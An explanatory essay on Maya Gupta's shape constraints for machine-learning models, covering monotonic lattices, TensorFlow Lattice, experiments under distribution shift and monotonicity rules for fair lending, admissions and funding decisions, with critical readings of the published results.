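# Maya Gupta on shape constraints as a way to specify and guarantee model behavior

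## What Gupta proposes and how the constraints are enforced

A shape constraint is a rule about how a model's output may change as its inputs change. The rule must hold for every possible input, including inputs not in the training data. Statisticians have fitted curves under such rules for decades. Maya Gupta, a machine-learning researcher who led Google's Glass Box team, worked out with colleagues how to impose them on large, flexible models, and presented them as a way to control what a learned model does.

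In September 2017, at a symposium of PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, Gupta gave the example of recommending nearby coffee shops on the basis of customer happiness and distance. A flexible curve fitted to distance does better than a straight line for shops close by, but for distant ones it goes wrong and starts recommending shops many miles away. This hardly matters in Tokyo, where there is always a shop around the corner, but it does in Montana. Gupta's remedy was to keep the flexible curve but not let it rise with distance. The only record of the talk is David Weinberger's live notes, Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning*. Weinberger warns at the start of errors and bad paraphrase, so the notes can be relied on for the substance of the example but not for its wording.

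Narayan and Zhao, two members of the team that built the group's software, give a firmer version in their 2020 post *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*. Their curve was sensible between 5 and 20 km, where there were plenty of training examples. But it scored shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away, which they attributed to noise in the sparse data.

Gupta earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2003 and taught electrical engineering at the University of Washington before joining Google in 2012. An undated Sloan Film Summit biography lists her as a senior staff research scientist there. Nearly all her papers on shape constraints have several authors, mostly Google colleagues.

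### The rules

The basic rule is monotonicity: raising one input never lowers the output. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write the model as f(x, z), where z is the input of interest and x stands for all the others. The model is monotonic in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

Where f has a slope, this means the slope in z is never negative. For an input like distance, the inequality is reversed.

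The same x appears on both sides, so the rule is *ceteris paribus*, meaning that it compares two cases whose inputs differ only in z. A shop 3 km away may still outrank a shop 1 km away if its reviews are better. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of used cars. The predicted value of a car must never go up with the distance it has been driven, yet a well-traveled sports car can be worth more than a nearly new hatchback. The choice of inputs is therefore part of what the rule means, because the comparison can hold fixed only what the model receives.

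The definition applies to every possible input and does not depend on a data sample or an average. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, require this of any shape constraint and give an example that fails the requirement. The example requires a model to be more sensitive to input A than to input B, with sensitivity measured by how much the output varies over the population. The same model could pass that test in one country and fail it in another. A shape constraint is a property of the function itself, so new users cannot break it, though the predictions may be inaccurate for them. By Weinberger's account, Gupta's 2017 talk also covered goals that do depend on the population, such as equal accuracy in India and the United States.

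Monotonicity leaves much of a model's behavior unspecified, so the group added more rules. Under *diminishing returns*, each additional unit of an input matters less than the one before, so a restaurant's first twenty reviews should raise its score more than the next twenty.

A *trust constraint* gives one input more influence when a second input indicates that it is reliable. For example, a shop's average rating should count for more when many people have rated it. Gupta and her co-authors credit the two formal versions of this idea to earlier work led by Andrew Cotter. Edgeworth trust, named after a notion in economics, requires that the slope of the score with respect to the rating never decrease as the number of reviews grows. Trapezoid trust requires that, as reviews accumulate, the score of a top-rated shop cannot fall and the score of a bottom-rated shop cannot rise, so the range of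 possible scores widens like a trapezoid. Unlike Edgeworth trust, it also requires monotonicity in the rating, but it still holds after the score is passed through any increasing function, which makes it easier to guarantee in a model with several layers.

A *dominance constraint* requires one input to affect the output more than another does. In a sales forecast, for example, last week's sales should matter more than sales two months ago. The strict version compares slopes everywhere, so it depends on the inputs' units, which may not be comparable (e.g. one more attendee at an event and one more bathroom stall per person). A looser version, range dominance, requires only that changing the dominant input from its minimum to its maximum affect the output at least as much as doing the same with the other input.

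The remaining constraints are less common. A trust constraint can be reversed, so that a shop's star rating matters less the farther away the shop is. Unimodality allows only one peak or valley, which suits an input with an ideal value. Joint monotonicity constrains how the output changes when two inputs increase together. For example, a hotel's predicted profit may fall when it adds a bed, but not when it adds both a bed and a guest to sleep in it.

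People usually impose a shape constraint because they believe the relationship it describes is true, but they can also impose one because they want the model to behave that way. Discussing a video-ranking system for YouTube in 2015, Gupta and colleagues noted that users tend to click on familiar videos even if fresh ones would make them happier in the long run, so a model trained on click data will not learn to favor freshness. Designers can add that preference directly by requiring that the score never fall as freshness rises.

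### What was new

Monotonic models are much older than this work. Isotonic regression, which replaces observed values with the closest values that run in the required order, was the subject of a book by 1972. Archer and Wang trained a monotonic neural network in 1993 by keeping its weights positive. Sill's 1998 network, which took maxima and then minima over groups of linear functions, was more flexible.

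Earlier methods were hard to scale. According to the survey that opens the 2015 paper, Archer and Wang's largest experiments had two inputs and 50 examples, and Sill's had ten inputs and 196 examples. Isotonic regression in several dimensions generally takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples. The experiments in the 2015 paper went up to sixteen inputs on one problem and 400 million training examples on another. Gupta's group also contributed the rules on pairs of inputs, and a type of model in which rules can be checked by comparing numbers that a person can read.

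### Calibrators and lattices

The simplest part of such a model is the calibrator, a one-input curve made of straight segments. The engineer fixes the positions of the joints in advance, and training sets the height of the curve at each joint. Suppose a distance calibrator has joints at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 km, and training sets their heights to 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.35. The curve rises between 20 and 30 km, which is the Montana problem. Because each segment is straight, four comparisons between neighboring heights are enough to check that the curve never rises between 0 and 30 km. Diminishing returns can also be checked by comparing the slopes of neighboring segments.

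A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one such curve per input. If every constrained curve is monotonic, so is the sum. But a GAM can't model interactions between inputs. An extra star adds the same amount to a shop's score whether three people rated it or three thousand, so the model can't give more weight to a rating based on more reviews.

For that the group used a lattice: a table of learned values on a grid of inputs, with the values between grid points filled in by interpolation. The idea comes from the tables of sines in the backs of old textbooks, and printers use three- and four-dimensional tables of the same sort to manage color. Gupta had worked on learning such tables from data since 2009. Take a small lattice that scores a shop from its rating r and the raters' confidence c, both scaled from 0 to 1, with these four corner values:

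| | Low confidence (c = 0) | High confidence (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating (r = 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High rating (r = 1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Any other shop gets a weighted average of the corners:

f(r, c) = 0.3(1 − r)(1 − c) + 0.1(1 − r)c + 0.6r(1 − c) + 0.9rc.

A shop in the middle of both scales scores 0.475. The slope in the rating is (0.6 − 0.3)(1 − c) + (0.9 − 0.1)c, or 0.3(1 − c) + 0.8c. It rises from 0.3 at no confidence to 0.8 at full confidence, so a better rating always raises the score, and raises it more when the raters are more confident. These corner values satisfy both versions of trust. The score is not monotonic in confidence, and it should not be, because confidence should raise the score of a well-rated shop and lower the score of a badly rated one.

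Changing the 0.6 to 0.2 makes the slope in the rating −0.1(1 − c) + 0.8c, which is negative whenever c is below 1/9. At those confidence levels, a higher rating lowers the model's output for a shop. A tester who tried confidence levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would see nothing wrong, and if few shops in the test data have such unsure raters, the fault would barely affect average accuracy. Comparing two corner values reveals it immediately, because 0.2 is less than 0.3.

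Gupta and colleagues proved in 2015 that this works in general. In a lattice with any number of inputs, the slope in one input is a weighted average of the differences between neighboring corners along that input, and the weights are never negative. The slope is therefore positive everywhere if all those differences are positive, and the rule fails at any edge where the difference is not. This means the comparisons catch every violation without ruling out any function that obeys the rule. Other kinds of model are harder to check. Checking a polynomial requires looking for roots of its derivative, and checking a large decision tree requires comparing all pairs of leaves.

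### Training

Each comparison is a linear inequality on the model's parameters, such as "this corner minus that corner is at least zero". Training then minimizes the usual prediction error subject to many such inequalities. The group's software does this by projection. As in ordinary training, it adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The adjustment may break some inequalities, so the software moves the parameters back toward the nearest point where all of them hold before taking the next batch.

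In the distance calibrator above, the projection changes only the heights 0.2 and 0.35, replacing them with the nearest permitted heights, 0.275 each, so the curve goes flat between 20 and 30 km. In the faulty lattice, it changes only the low-confidence corners, from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25 each.

An exact projection after every batch would be slow when many inequalities overlap. In the 2020 paper, Gupta and colleagues instead run ten steps of Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method that handles one subset of the inequalities at a time. At the end of training they run a longer projection, which enforces the constraints to within numerical precision. The guarantee therefore applies to the finished model, but the parameters may slightly violate the constraints during training.

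The two-input rules added 10 to 20% to training time compared with models trained without them. That figure does not measure how much time monotonicity itself adds. In the 2015 paper, training without monotonicity was generally 10 to 1,000 times faster. One sixteen-input model took about five hours to train on 20,000 examples, and most of that time went into handling the constraints.

Early accuracy results were good when the constraints were true of the problem. In deciding whether two listings describe the same business, the 2015 lattice was right on 81.9% of test pairs. The same model without monotonicity constraints was right on 81.4%, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees, with no guarantee of monotonicity) on 81.2%. The half-point gain from the constraints is small, but they could easily have reduced accuracy. There were 8,000 training examples, many of them hard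 to classify, and the constraints probably kept the model from fitting noise.

### Many inputs

The weakness of a lattice is that its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two grid points per input, a lattice with D inputs has 2^D parameters, or four for the shop example, 65,536 for sixteen inputs and about a million for twenty. The 2015 paper put the practical limit at not much more than twenty inputs.

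Canini, Cotter and colleagues, in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (2016), got around this by adding up many small lattices, each using only a few inputs. One of their experiments had 54 inputs, for which a single lattice would need about 18 quadrillion parameters. The sum of the small lattices is monotonic in an input if every lattice that uses the input is monotonic in it and no lattice has a negative weight. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method excludes some permissible functions. It also can't represent interactions between inputs that never share a lattice, so the grouping matters. The algorithm first trains a tiny lattice on every pair of inputs and measures how much its surface twists by squaring the difference between the slopes of opposite edges. (For the coffee shop, this is (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25.) It then tries to group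 the inputs so that the two inputs in each of the most twisted pairs share a lattice.

A year later, *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) stacked these parts into deeper models. Layers of calibrators and small lattices alternate with layers that mix their inputs linearly, and the mixing weights on monotonic inputs may not be negative. An increasing function of an increasing function is increasing, so the guarantee holds for the whole network. Calibrators clip any value outside their range to the nearest end, so a shop 60 km away counts as one at the limit. The gain from depth was modest on a standard test, predicting from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. The deep network, with about twelve times as many parameters as an ensemble of small lattices, scored 86.08% against the ensemble's 85.87%.

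*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019), a paper from outside Google, criticizes lattices as computationally demanding to build, structurally rigid, and prone to step-like relationships because of interpolation. The objection about computation is fair for a single large lattice but weaker for ensembles. The complaint about steps seems overstated, since an interpolated surface is continuous and at worst has creases along the grid lines. The paper proposes training an ordinary neural network with an added penalty for monotonicity violations. This leaves the network's design unchanged, but the penalty only discourages violations and doesn't rule them out.

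Google released the group's methods as an open-source library, TensorFlow Lattice. Milani Fard (2020) announces the February 2020 version, listing Gupta among the contributors, and illustrates it with a model that predicts clicks on restaurants. The engineer declares, input by input, that the prediction must rise with the average rating and, at a diminishing rate, with the number of reviews, and that the rating counts for more when there are more reviews. The engineer adds in one more line that users prefer restaurants marked "$$" to those marked "$". The library turns each declaration into inequalities and trains the model to satisfy them.

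Enforcing monotonicity alone no longer requires a lattice. According to *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026), it is now a standard option in production software for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. Lattices are still used where the problem itself requires monotonicity. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them to predict cumulative probabilities, which by definition can never decrease. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues left open whether neural networks or decision trees could be checked for the rules on pairs of inputs or trained to obey them.

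## Behavior on unfamiliar data: what is guaranteed and what was measured

Gupta's group claims that a shape constraint holds on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, because of how the models are built. The group also claims that constrained models predict better under distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shape constraints can improve generalization, "especially when the distribution shifts between the train and test data". The guarantee does not imply better predictions, so only experiments can establish this second claim.

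### Direction without size

Where training examples are sparse, very little determines what a flexible model does. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that infinitely many processes can match on a finite stretch of data and differ arbitrarily outside it. It compares the sine function with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007, so slightly noisy data from that range can't show which of them is right. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

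The model still gives an answer on unfamiliar data. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a neural network extends its outermost fitted piece indefinitely, whether that piece is sloping or flat.

A lattice can also go wrong in sparse regions because of how it fits the dense ones. Suppose it has one input running from 0 to 1, with a grid point at each end, and nearly all the training examples lie below 0.2. If noise makes the labels fall by 0.02 over that stretch, the best-fitting line falls by 0.1 over the whole range. A model constrained not to decrease would stay flat, and its output would differ from that line by at most 0.01 in the dense stretch. Gupta and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their 2015 work on ranking YouTube videos, where values in sparse parts of the lattice appeared to break monotonicity because this let the model fit the dense parts more closely.

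Ordinary regularizers, which penalize complicated functions, can make a model extrapolate more sensibly, but Milani Fard points out that they can't guarantee this across the whole input space. Penalizing monotonicity violations doesn't guarantee monotonicity either. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, compared risk models on synthetic data in which higher exposure always meant higher risk. On test pairs that included some chosen to provoke violations, unconstrained models violated monotonicity 38.5 to 40.4% of the time, networks trained with a penalty did so 34.5 to 35.6% of the time, and models that were monotonic by construction never did. A heavier penalty would have lowered the penalized networks' violation rate, but probably also their accuracy.

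What monotonicity pins down can be written in one line. If the output never falls as z rises, then for z₁ < z < z₂

f(x, z₁) ≤ f(x, z) ≤ f(x, z₂).

Across a gap in the data, the prediction must lie between the predictions on either side. Past the last data point, only one of the two bounds remains. If a coffee-shop curve is at 0.2 at 20 km, it may take any value up to 0.2 at 30 km. If hardly anyone travels that far and the right score is 0.01, a score of 0.2 satisfies the constraint but is badly wrong. A model that gives every shop the same score also satisfies the constraint. The bounds also assume that the other inputs, x, stay fixed. If new users differ from the old ones in those inputs too, the predictions at z₁ and z₂ may themselves be guesses.

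### Beyond the end of the range

Calibrators clip out-of-range inputs, so their curves are flat below the minimum input and above the maximum. In *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (2018), Gupta, Bahri and colleagues explain that monotonicity still holds, because a flat curve never reverses. Diminishing returns do not hold everywhere, because the curve gets steeper where it leaves the flat stretch below the minimum. They therefore guarantee diminishing returns only for inputs above the minimum, and accelerating returns only for inputs below the maximum.

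A flat extension is usually safer than a steep one, but it ignores differences beyond the end of the range. If the range ends at 30 km, shops at 30 km and 300 km get the same score when their other inputs match. A well-reviewed shop 300 km away can still outrank a mediocre one nearby, so clipping reduces the Montana problem but doesn't remove it. The engineer can set a wider range, but no data will support the height of the curve on the added stretch. In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, the joints of the curves were at quantiles of the training data, and a shifted population could easily contain values past the last joint.

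Tree ensembles have the same limitation. In Tan's stress tests, their scores flattened beyond the training range, while a model with a strictly increasing output still ranked cases.

### Tests on shifted data

The clearest comparison in the 2020 paper uses 10,285 apps from the Google Play Store. Gupta and colleagues predicted the logarithm of an app's installs from its number of reviews, average rating, price, download size and content rating. They trained on the "Family" category, 18% of the apps, and tested on all the others. The monotonicity rules required predicted installs to rise with reviews and rating and fall with price. They also split the apps at random, trained on 80% of them, and added category as a sixth input. The table gives test error, the mean squared error on examples not used in training.

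| Rules imposed | Test error on other categories | Test error on a random split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.279 | 1.234 |
| Monotonicity | 1.276 | 1.236 |
| Monotonicity and Edgeworth trust | 1.279 | 1.229 |
| Monotonicity and range dominance | 1.250 | 1.237 |
| All of these | 1.252 | 1.246 |

Monotonicity alone made almost no difference in the shifted column, where the errors of 1.276 and 1.279 are hard to tell apart because each has a margin of about ±0.003. Adding dominance lowered the error by about 2%. On the random split, no constrained model differed detectably from the unconstrained one.

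The reported gain from range dominance may be too high, because the group tried the constraint on different pairs of inputs and reported the best rules. These were that reviews outweigh price and that price outweighs rating. Few engineers would have insisted in advance that price should matter more than rating, and if the group used the test apps to choose the rules, part of the gain is luck. The margins of error don't account for this, since they come from retraining on one fixed split and reflect only the randomness of training.

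The shifted test also used fewer training examples (about 1,850 apps, compared with about 8,200 for the random test), so the design can't separate the effect of shift from the effect of having less data. The paper mentions both in explaining why the constraints had no effect on the random split.

Constraints can also help when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. On the census income data, Canini and colleagues found that monotonicity slightly lowered a lattice's training accuracy but raised its test accuracy from 84.96% to 85.36%. The 2020 paper gives two more examples, both using random splits. The first forecast weekly sales of 811 products. Giving the unconstrained lattice more weeks of history improved its fit to the training data but made it worse on the test data. Monotonicity reduced this problem, and requiring recent weeks to outweigh distant ones reduced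 it further. The second predicted climbing success on Mount Rainier from 464 days of records. Allowing the predictions only a single peak over humidity and month cut the error from 0.030 to 0.027, though the group got the idea for this rule from the same dataset.

With plenty of data, a shape constraint may have nothing to correct. In a wine-rating problem from the 2018 paper, with 84,642 training examples, requiring diminishing returns in price barely changed the error because the models had already learned the right shape without the constraint.

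The 2020 paper's other shifted test is closer to how Google would use such a model. The task was to tell which of two intents lay behind a search query, with 300,000 training examples from the United States and 350,000 test examples from other countries. Domain experts chose the rules beforehand, so selection is not a concern. With monotonicity on 11 of the 19 inputs, the test error across all the other countries was 0.752. Adding Edgeworth trust and range dominance lowered it to 0.750. Using trapezoid trust instead raised it to 0.764, although that model obeyed its rules in every country. The paper attributes the higher error to the tighter restrictions that trapezoid rules place on the calibrators.

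The comparison has no unconstrained baseline, so it measures what the two-input rules add to monotonicity but not the effect of monotonicity itself. An earlier test, which the 2020 paper cites to support its claim about shift, has the same gap. In that test, Seungil You and colleagues also trained on American queries and tested on queries from 20 other countries. Their best network scored 72.59%, against 72.02% for an older type of monotonic network, but every model they compared was monotonic.

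Gupta and colleagues single out their 2018 puzzle-sales experiment as showing the most value from constraints. They predicted six-month sales of wooden jigsaw puzzles from each puzzle's average star rating on Amazon, its number of reviews and their average length. They split the data by time, with 156 examples for training, 169 for tuning and 200 for testing. Most training examples had between 1 and 15 reviews. In that range the curves with and without a diminishing-returns rule were very similar, so the rule mainly affected the curve where data were scarce.

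The additional rules reduced test error within each type of model. The error of a lattice ensemble fell from 8838 to 8315, and that of a calibrated linear model, which is a GAM built from calibrators, fell from 8270 to 8189. A neural network already constrained to be concave improved from 7931 to 6927 when the group also required its output to increase with the number of reviews. But an ordinary neural network with no constraints had the lowest error, 5652, so on this shifted dataset the choice of model type mattered more than the added rules.

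These figures are not very reliable, because each comes from a single final training run and 200 test cases. The same paper shows how misleading one run can be. In predicting the prices of internet domain names, the unconstrained network had a test error of 2.00, hundreds of times higher than its error on the tuning data. When the group retrained it 100 times, only 6 runs had an error that high.

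### The cost and the case for paying it

Constraints can also make predictions worse. In query-result matching, the model estimates how well a search result fits a query, on a scale from 0 to 4 set by human raters. The 2018 paper used 1.28 million training examples and drew the 366,440 test examples from the same distribution. Fourteen of the fifteen inputs had a monotonicity constraint. The table gives the test errors.

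| Model | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice ensemble, unconstrained | 0.639 | 0.658 |
| Lattice ensemble, monotonic | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| Calibrated linear model, unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Calibrated linear model, monotonic | 0.701 | 0.710 |

Monotonicity constraints raised the lattice ensemble's error by 0.015 on the full data. Even the "unconstrained" ensemble had monotonic calibrators, so the increase comes only from constraining the lattices. The constraints improved the calibrated linear model at both data sizes. On the full data, reduced overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model had over a million examples from which to learn just fifteen one-input curves. The constraints may have helped the training procedure find a better solution.

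Gupta and colleagues attribute the lattice ensemble's loss to sparse regions, where obeying the rule uses up flexibility that could have helped the model fit the dense regions. They think the tradeoff is worthwhile because real queries don't follow the training distribution, and a model that behaves sensibly everywhere will avoid "embarrassing errors" and be easier to debug. The experiment can't confirm this. Its test queries came from the same distribution as its training queries, so it measured the constraint's drawback but not any benefit on queries from a different distribution.

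The YouTube work comes closer to a proper test. The models were trained on clicks on videos that the existing system had already ranked highly, but the new model had to rank all videos. On held-out click data, the unconstrained lattice was about 0.5% better at picking the preferred video of a pair, but in live experiments the monotonic models did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the biased sample of clicks. Their later defense predicts such a result. It occurred even though they conceded that the rules were only roughly true of viewers, since a very popular video eventually loses its appeal. But they published no figures for the live results. Engagement also differs from pairwise accuracy, so a rule could raise engagement by promoting videos people enjoy without improving predictions of their clicks.

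The 2018 paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy, describing shape constraints as a form of *poka-yoke*, a manufacturing term for mistake-proofing. Companies retrain their models on fresh data, which may contain noise or examples planted to mislead the model. A constraint enforced in training carries over to each new version, so engineers don't have to find the same fault again every time.

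This seems right, but it covers only the faults someone thought to rule out, and if a rule stops being true, retraining can't correct it. The paper also reports that lattice ensembles were far more stable than neural networks. Over five retrainings on a tenth of the query data, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.002 for the ensembles and 1.69 for the unconstrained network. But the 0.002 is for lattice ensembles as a group, so the stability may come from the lattices and have little to do with the rules.

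### Independent tests

Studies from outside Google give mixed support to the claim about accuracy. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees to predict loan defaults with and without monotonicity constraints, using three software libraries and five public datasets. Koklev split one dataset, from the lender Lending Club, by time, training on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing on loans from 2017 and 2018. The study measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Constraining three of that dataset's eight inputs changed AUC by about 0.1% or less, and every detectable change was a loss. With over 800,000 training loans, the trees may have had little to gain from the constraints.

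Monotonicity constraints did not reliably help on small datasets either. On records of 7,352 Polish companies, with rules on 41 of 64 inputs and a random split, they reduced AUC by 2.0 to 2.9%. Koklev suggests that the loss is larger where the rules conflict with the true relationships, and with 41 rules, some may well have been wrong.

The constraints did better on Tan's synthetic data. When Tan multiplied all exposures by eight, the AUC of a monotonic recurrent network fell by 0.039, while the AUCs of two unconstrained recurrent networks fell by 0.054 and 0.116. (Recurrent networks read a series step by step.) The monotonic network never broke the rule under any shift, while each of the others broke it more than 50,000 times. However, Tan generated the data so that the rule was true, and the networks differed in design as well as in constraint.

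A model's design can substantially affect how well it handles unfamiliar data, even without a monotonicity constraint. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of the training data of 40 datasets and tested models on the missing regions. A model that adds up smooth curves and pairwise terms lost less accuracy there than boosted trees. Some of lattice models' robustness could likewise come from their smoothness.

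In another test, Tan tripled the exposures of a random half of the test cases without changing which cases counted as bad. All the models got worse, and the monotonic network's AUC fell to 0.775, about level with the unconstrained models. Tripling a safe case's exposures can raise its score above that of a risky case with ordinary exposures, and a monotonic model can't correct for this because its score can never fall when exposure rises.

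## Rules for lending, admissions and funding decisions

In a loan or admissions decision, a monotonicity constraint may be worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Most people would object to a credit model that lowered an applicant's score for paying a bill early, even if the data supported it. Wang and Gupta propose using monotonicity constraints to build social norms of this kind into a model, so that certain facts about a person can count in their favor but never against them.

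They describe two principles. *No unfair penalization* covers things a person deserves credit for, such as good grades or prompt payment. *Favor the less fortunate* covers need, so if two funding requests are otherwise alike, the one from the poorer school must not score lower. Both principles use the same formula, but their justifications differ. Good grades usually do predict success, so a rule against penalizing them mostly corrects errors. A school's poverty may predict nothing about a project, so favoring poorer schools is a choice about who should benefit.

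Wang and Gupta call the method deontological, which in ethics means judging an act by whether it follows a rule. They call most other work on fairness in machine learning consequentialist, because it sets targets for how groups fare on average. A monotonicity constraint instead sets a rule for comparisons between individuals.

A model can meet a group target and still treat individuals absurdly. In one of the paper's examples, men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Half of each group gets in, so the acceptance rates are equal, but at any given height, sex alone decides who is accepted.

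### Targets for group rates

Gupta also worked on group targets. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, a paper she co-wrote, trained classifiers under requirements of the form

rate(A) ≥ κ · rate(B),

where the rate is the share of a group that gets a positive decision and the user chooses κ. Setting κ to 0.8 gives the "80% rule" in US law, under which certain decisions must favor one group at least 80% as often as another. They tried this on census data in which about six times as many men as women had incomes above $50,000. For any chosen ratio between the sexes, their classifier was more accurate than an earlier method. It was also easier to control, since the earlier method's setting had no clear interpretation.

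Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, again including Gupta, extended the approach to nonlinear models in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) and listed many goals that fit it. One goal, *no lost benefits*, requires a new model to give each group positive decisions at least as often as the model it replaces. They had met this goal in practice but not in the literature. They prefer constraints to weighted penalties because a constraint "has absolute meaning". A requirement to find 80% of the true positives in India means the same thing whether the model has one such requirement or a hundred. Stakeholders can therefore state the rate they want and leave the weighting to the software. Gupta expressed the same attitude in a 2017 talk, according to Joho the Blog.

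But group rates depend on the population, so meeting a target in training doesn't guarantee meeting it later. When Goh and colleagues limited how many decisions a new model could change, the result was very close to the target on the training data but less close on held-out data. A monotonicity constraint holds on new data as well as on the training data.

The version of Cotter and colleagues' method that has theoretical guarantees picks one of several models at random for each case, so two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. They also tested versions without the randomness, but these have no such guarantees.

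### Three experiments

Wang and Gupta tested their rules on three public datasets. They used GAMs throughout because they thought it most compelling to show that even simple nonlinear models break the norms. The table gives results on test data. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases.

| Task | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
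| Credit default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School projects | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The first task was to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Wang and Gupta imagined a school using the prediction to guide admissions or scholarships. At an LSAT score of 15, an ordinary neural network rated a GPA of 2.7 above one of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Boosted trees and the unconstrained GAM made similar errors.

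Few of the 19,064 training examples came from students with such low scores, although the total seems like plenty for two inputs. Wang and Gupta add that accurate data could produce the same fault. For example, if one large university gave every student a 2.7, that grade would no longer indicate a weak student.

The accuracy figures are almost no help in judging how much the rules worsen predictions. Since 94.86% of the students passed, predicting "pass" for everyone would do about as well as any of these models. The constrained GAM's lead is about four more correct predictions among some 5,400 students.

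The credit data cover 30,000 Taiwanese card users. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, and their default rates were erratic. The unconstrained two-input model fit this noise and predicted that people five or six months overdue were less likely to default than people two or three months overdue. A monotonicity constraint removed the reversal with no visible loss of accuracy.

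With all 24 inputs and a rule on each of six months of repayment history, test accuracy fell by 1.16 points. Wang and Gupta attribute this to sampling randomness, because training accuracy was almost unchanged (82.44% without the rules and 82.35% with them). With about 6,000 test cases, each test accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the two figures came from separate samples, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce.

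But both models were presumably tested on the same people, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagreed. The constrained model got about 70 more cases wrong. Chance could plausibly produce that gap only if the models disagreed on more than 1,200 cases, a fifth of the test set, which seems unlikely for two such similar models. The steady training accuracy is still hard to explain, since a harmful constraint should also worsen the fit to the training data. An unlucky training run might explain it.

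Koklev tested monotonicity constraints on the same Taiwanese data. Constraining nine of the 23 inputs lowered the AUC of boosted trees by 0.8 to 1.2%, depending on the software, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. A small real loss therefore looks more likely than chance. The loss matters more than its size suggests because about 78% of the card users did not default. The unconstrained GAM beat a blanket prediction of "no default" by only about four points, and the constrained GAM lost more than a quarter of that advantage.

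The third dataset has 619,327 projects teachers posted on DonorsChoose.org, a site where donors fund classroom requests. The model predicts which projects the site would label "exciting", a label that depends partly on whether the project was fully funded. Wang and Gupta required the score not to fall as a school's poverty level rose or as the project reached more students. Without these rules, the two-input model scored projects from the second-poorest of four groups of schools lower than projects from the next richer group, however many students the project reached.

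The unchanged AUC of 0.746 is more convincing than the law school result because the dataset is so large. But the two constrained inputs predict almost nothing by themselves (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance), so constraining them could lower the model's AUC only slightly. The same rule could lower it much more if applied to an input that mattered more to the predictions.

Wang and Gupta also measured the largest amount by which any richer group's rate of positive decisions exceeded a poorer group's. With 28 inputs, the rules cut this gap from 0.0075 to 0.0026. Among projects that really were exciting, it fell only from 0.0040 to 0.0033. With two inputs, both gaps nearly vanished.

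### What the rule does to group averages

That improvement is not guaranteed. One-sided statistical parity requires that the group meant to be favored does not receive a lower average score. A model can favor poorer applicants in every individual comparison and still fail this test. Suppose a college scores applicants by family income and by how active they are outside class:

| | Score, low activity | Score, high activity | Share with high activity | Average score |
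|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer applicants | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Richer applicants | 0.2 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.60 |

The poorer applicant scores 0.1 higher at each level of activity, so the rule holds. But most richer applicants are in the high-activity group, perhaps because they don't need an after-school job, and their average score is 0.2 higher. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

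Wang and Gupta proved a limit on how large the reversal can be. If scores are never negative, then

richer average ≤ C × poorer average,

where C is the largest density ratio: the most by which any activity level is more common among richer applicants than among poorer ones. High activity is four times as common among the richer applicants (80% against 20%), so C is 4.

The first step of the proof replaces each richer applicant's score with the score a poorer applicant with the same activity would get. By monotonicity, this cannot lower the richer group's average, which here rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The second step replaces the richer group's mix of activity levels with the poorer group's. No level is more than four times as common among the richer applicants as among the poorer ones, so the 0.70 can be at most four times the poorer group's average of 0.40.

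The resulting ceiling is 1.60, which rules nothing out if scores run from 0 to 1. The actual ratio of the averages is only 1.5, but no tighter bound is possible from C alone. If everyone with low activity scored 0 and everyone with high activity scored 0.8, the averages would be 0.64 and 0.16, a ratio of exactly four to one.

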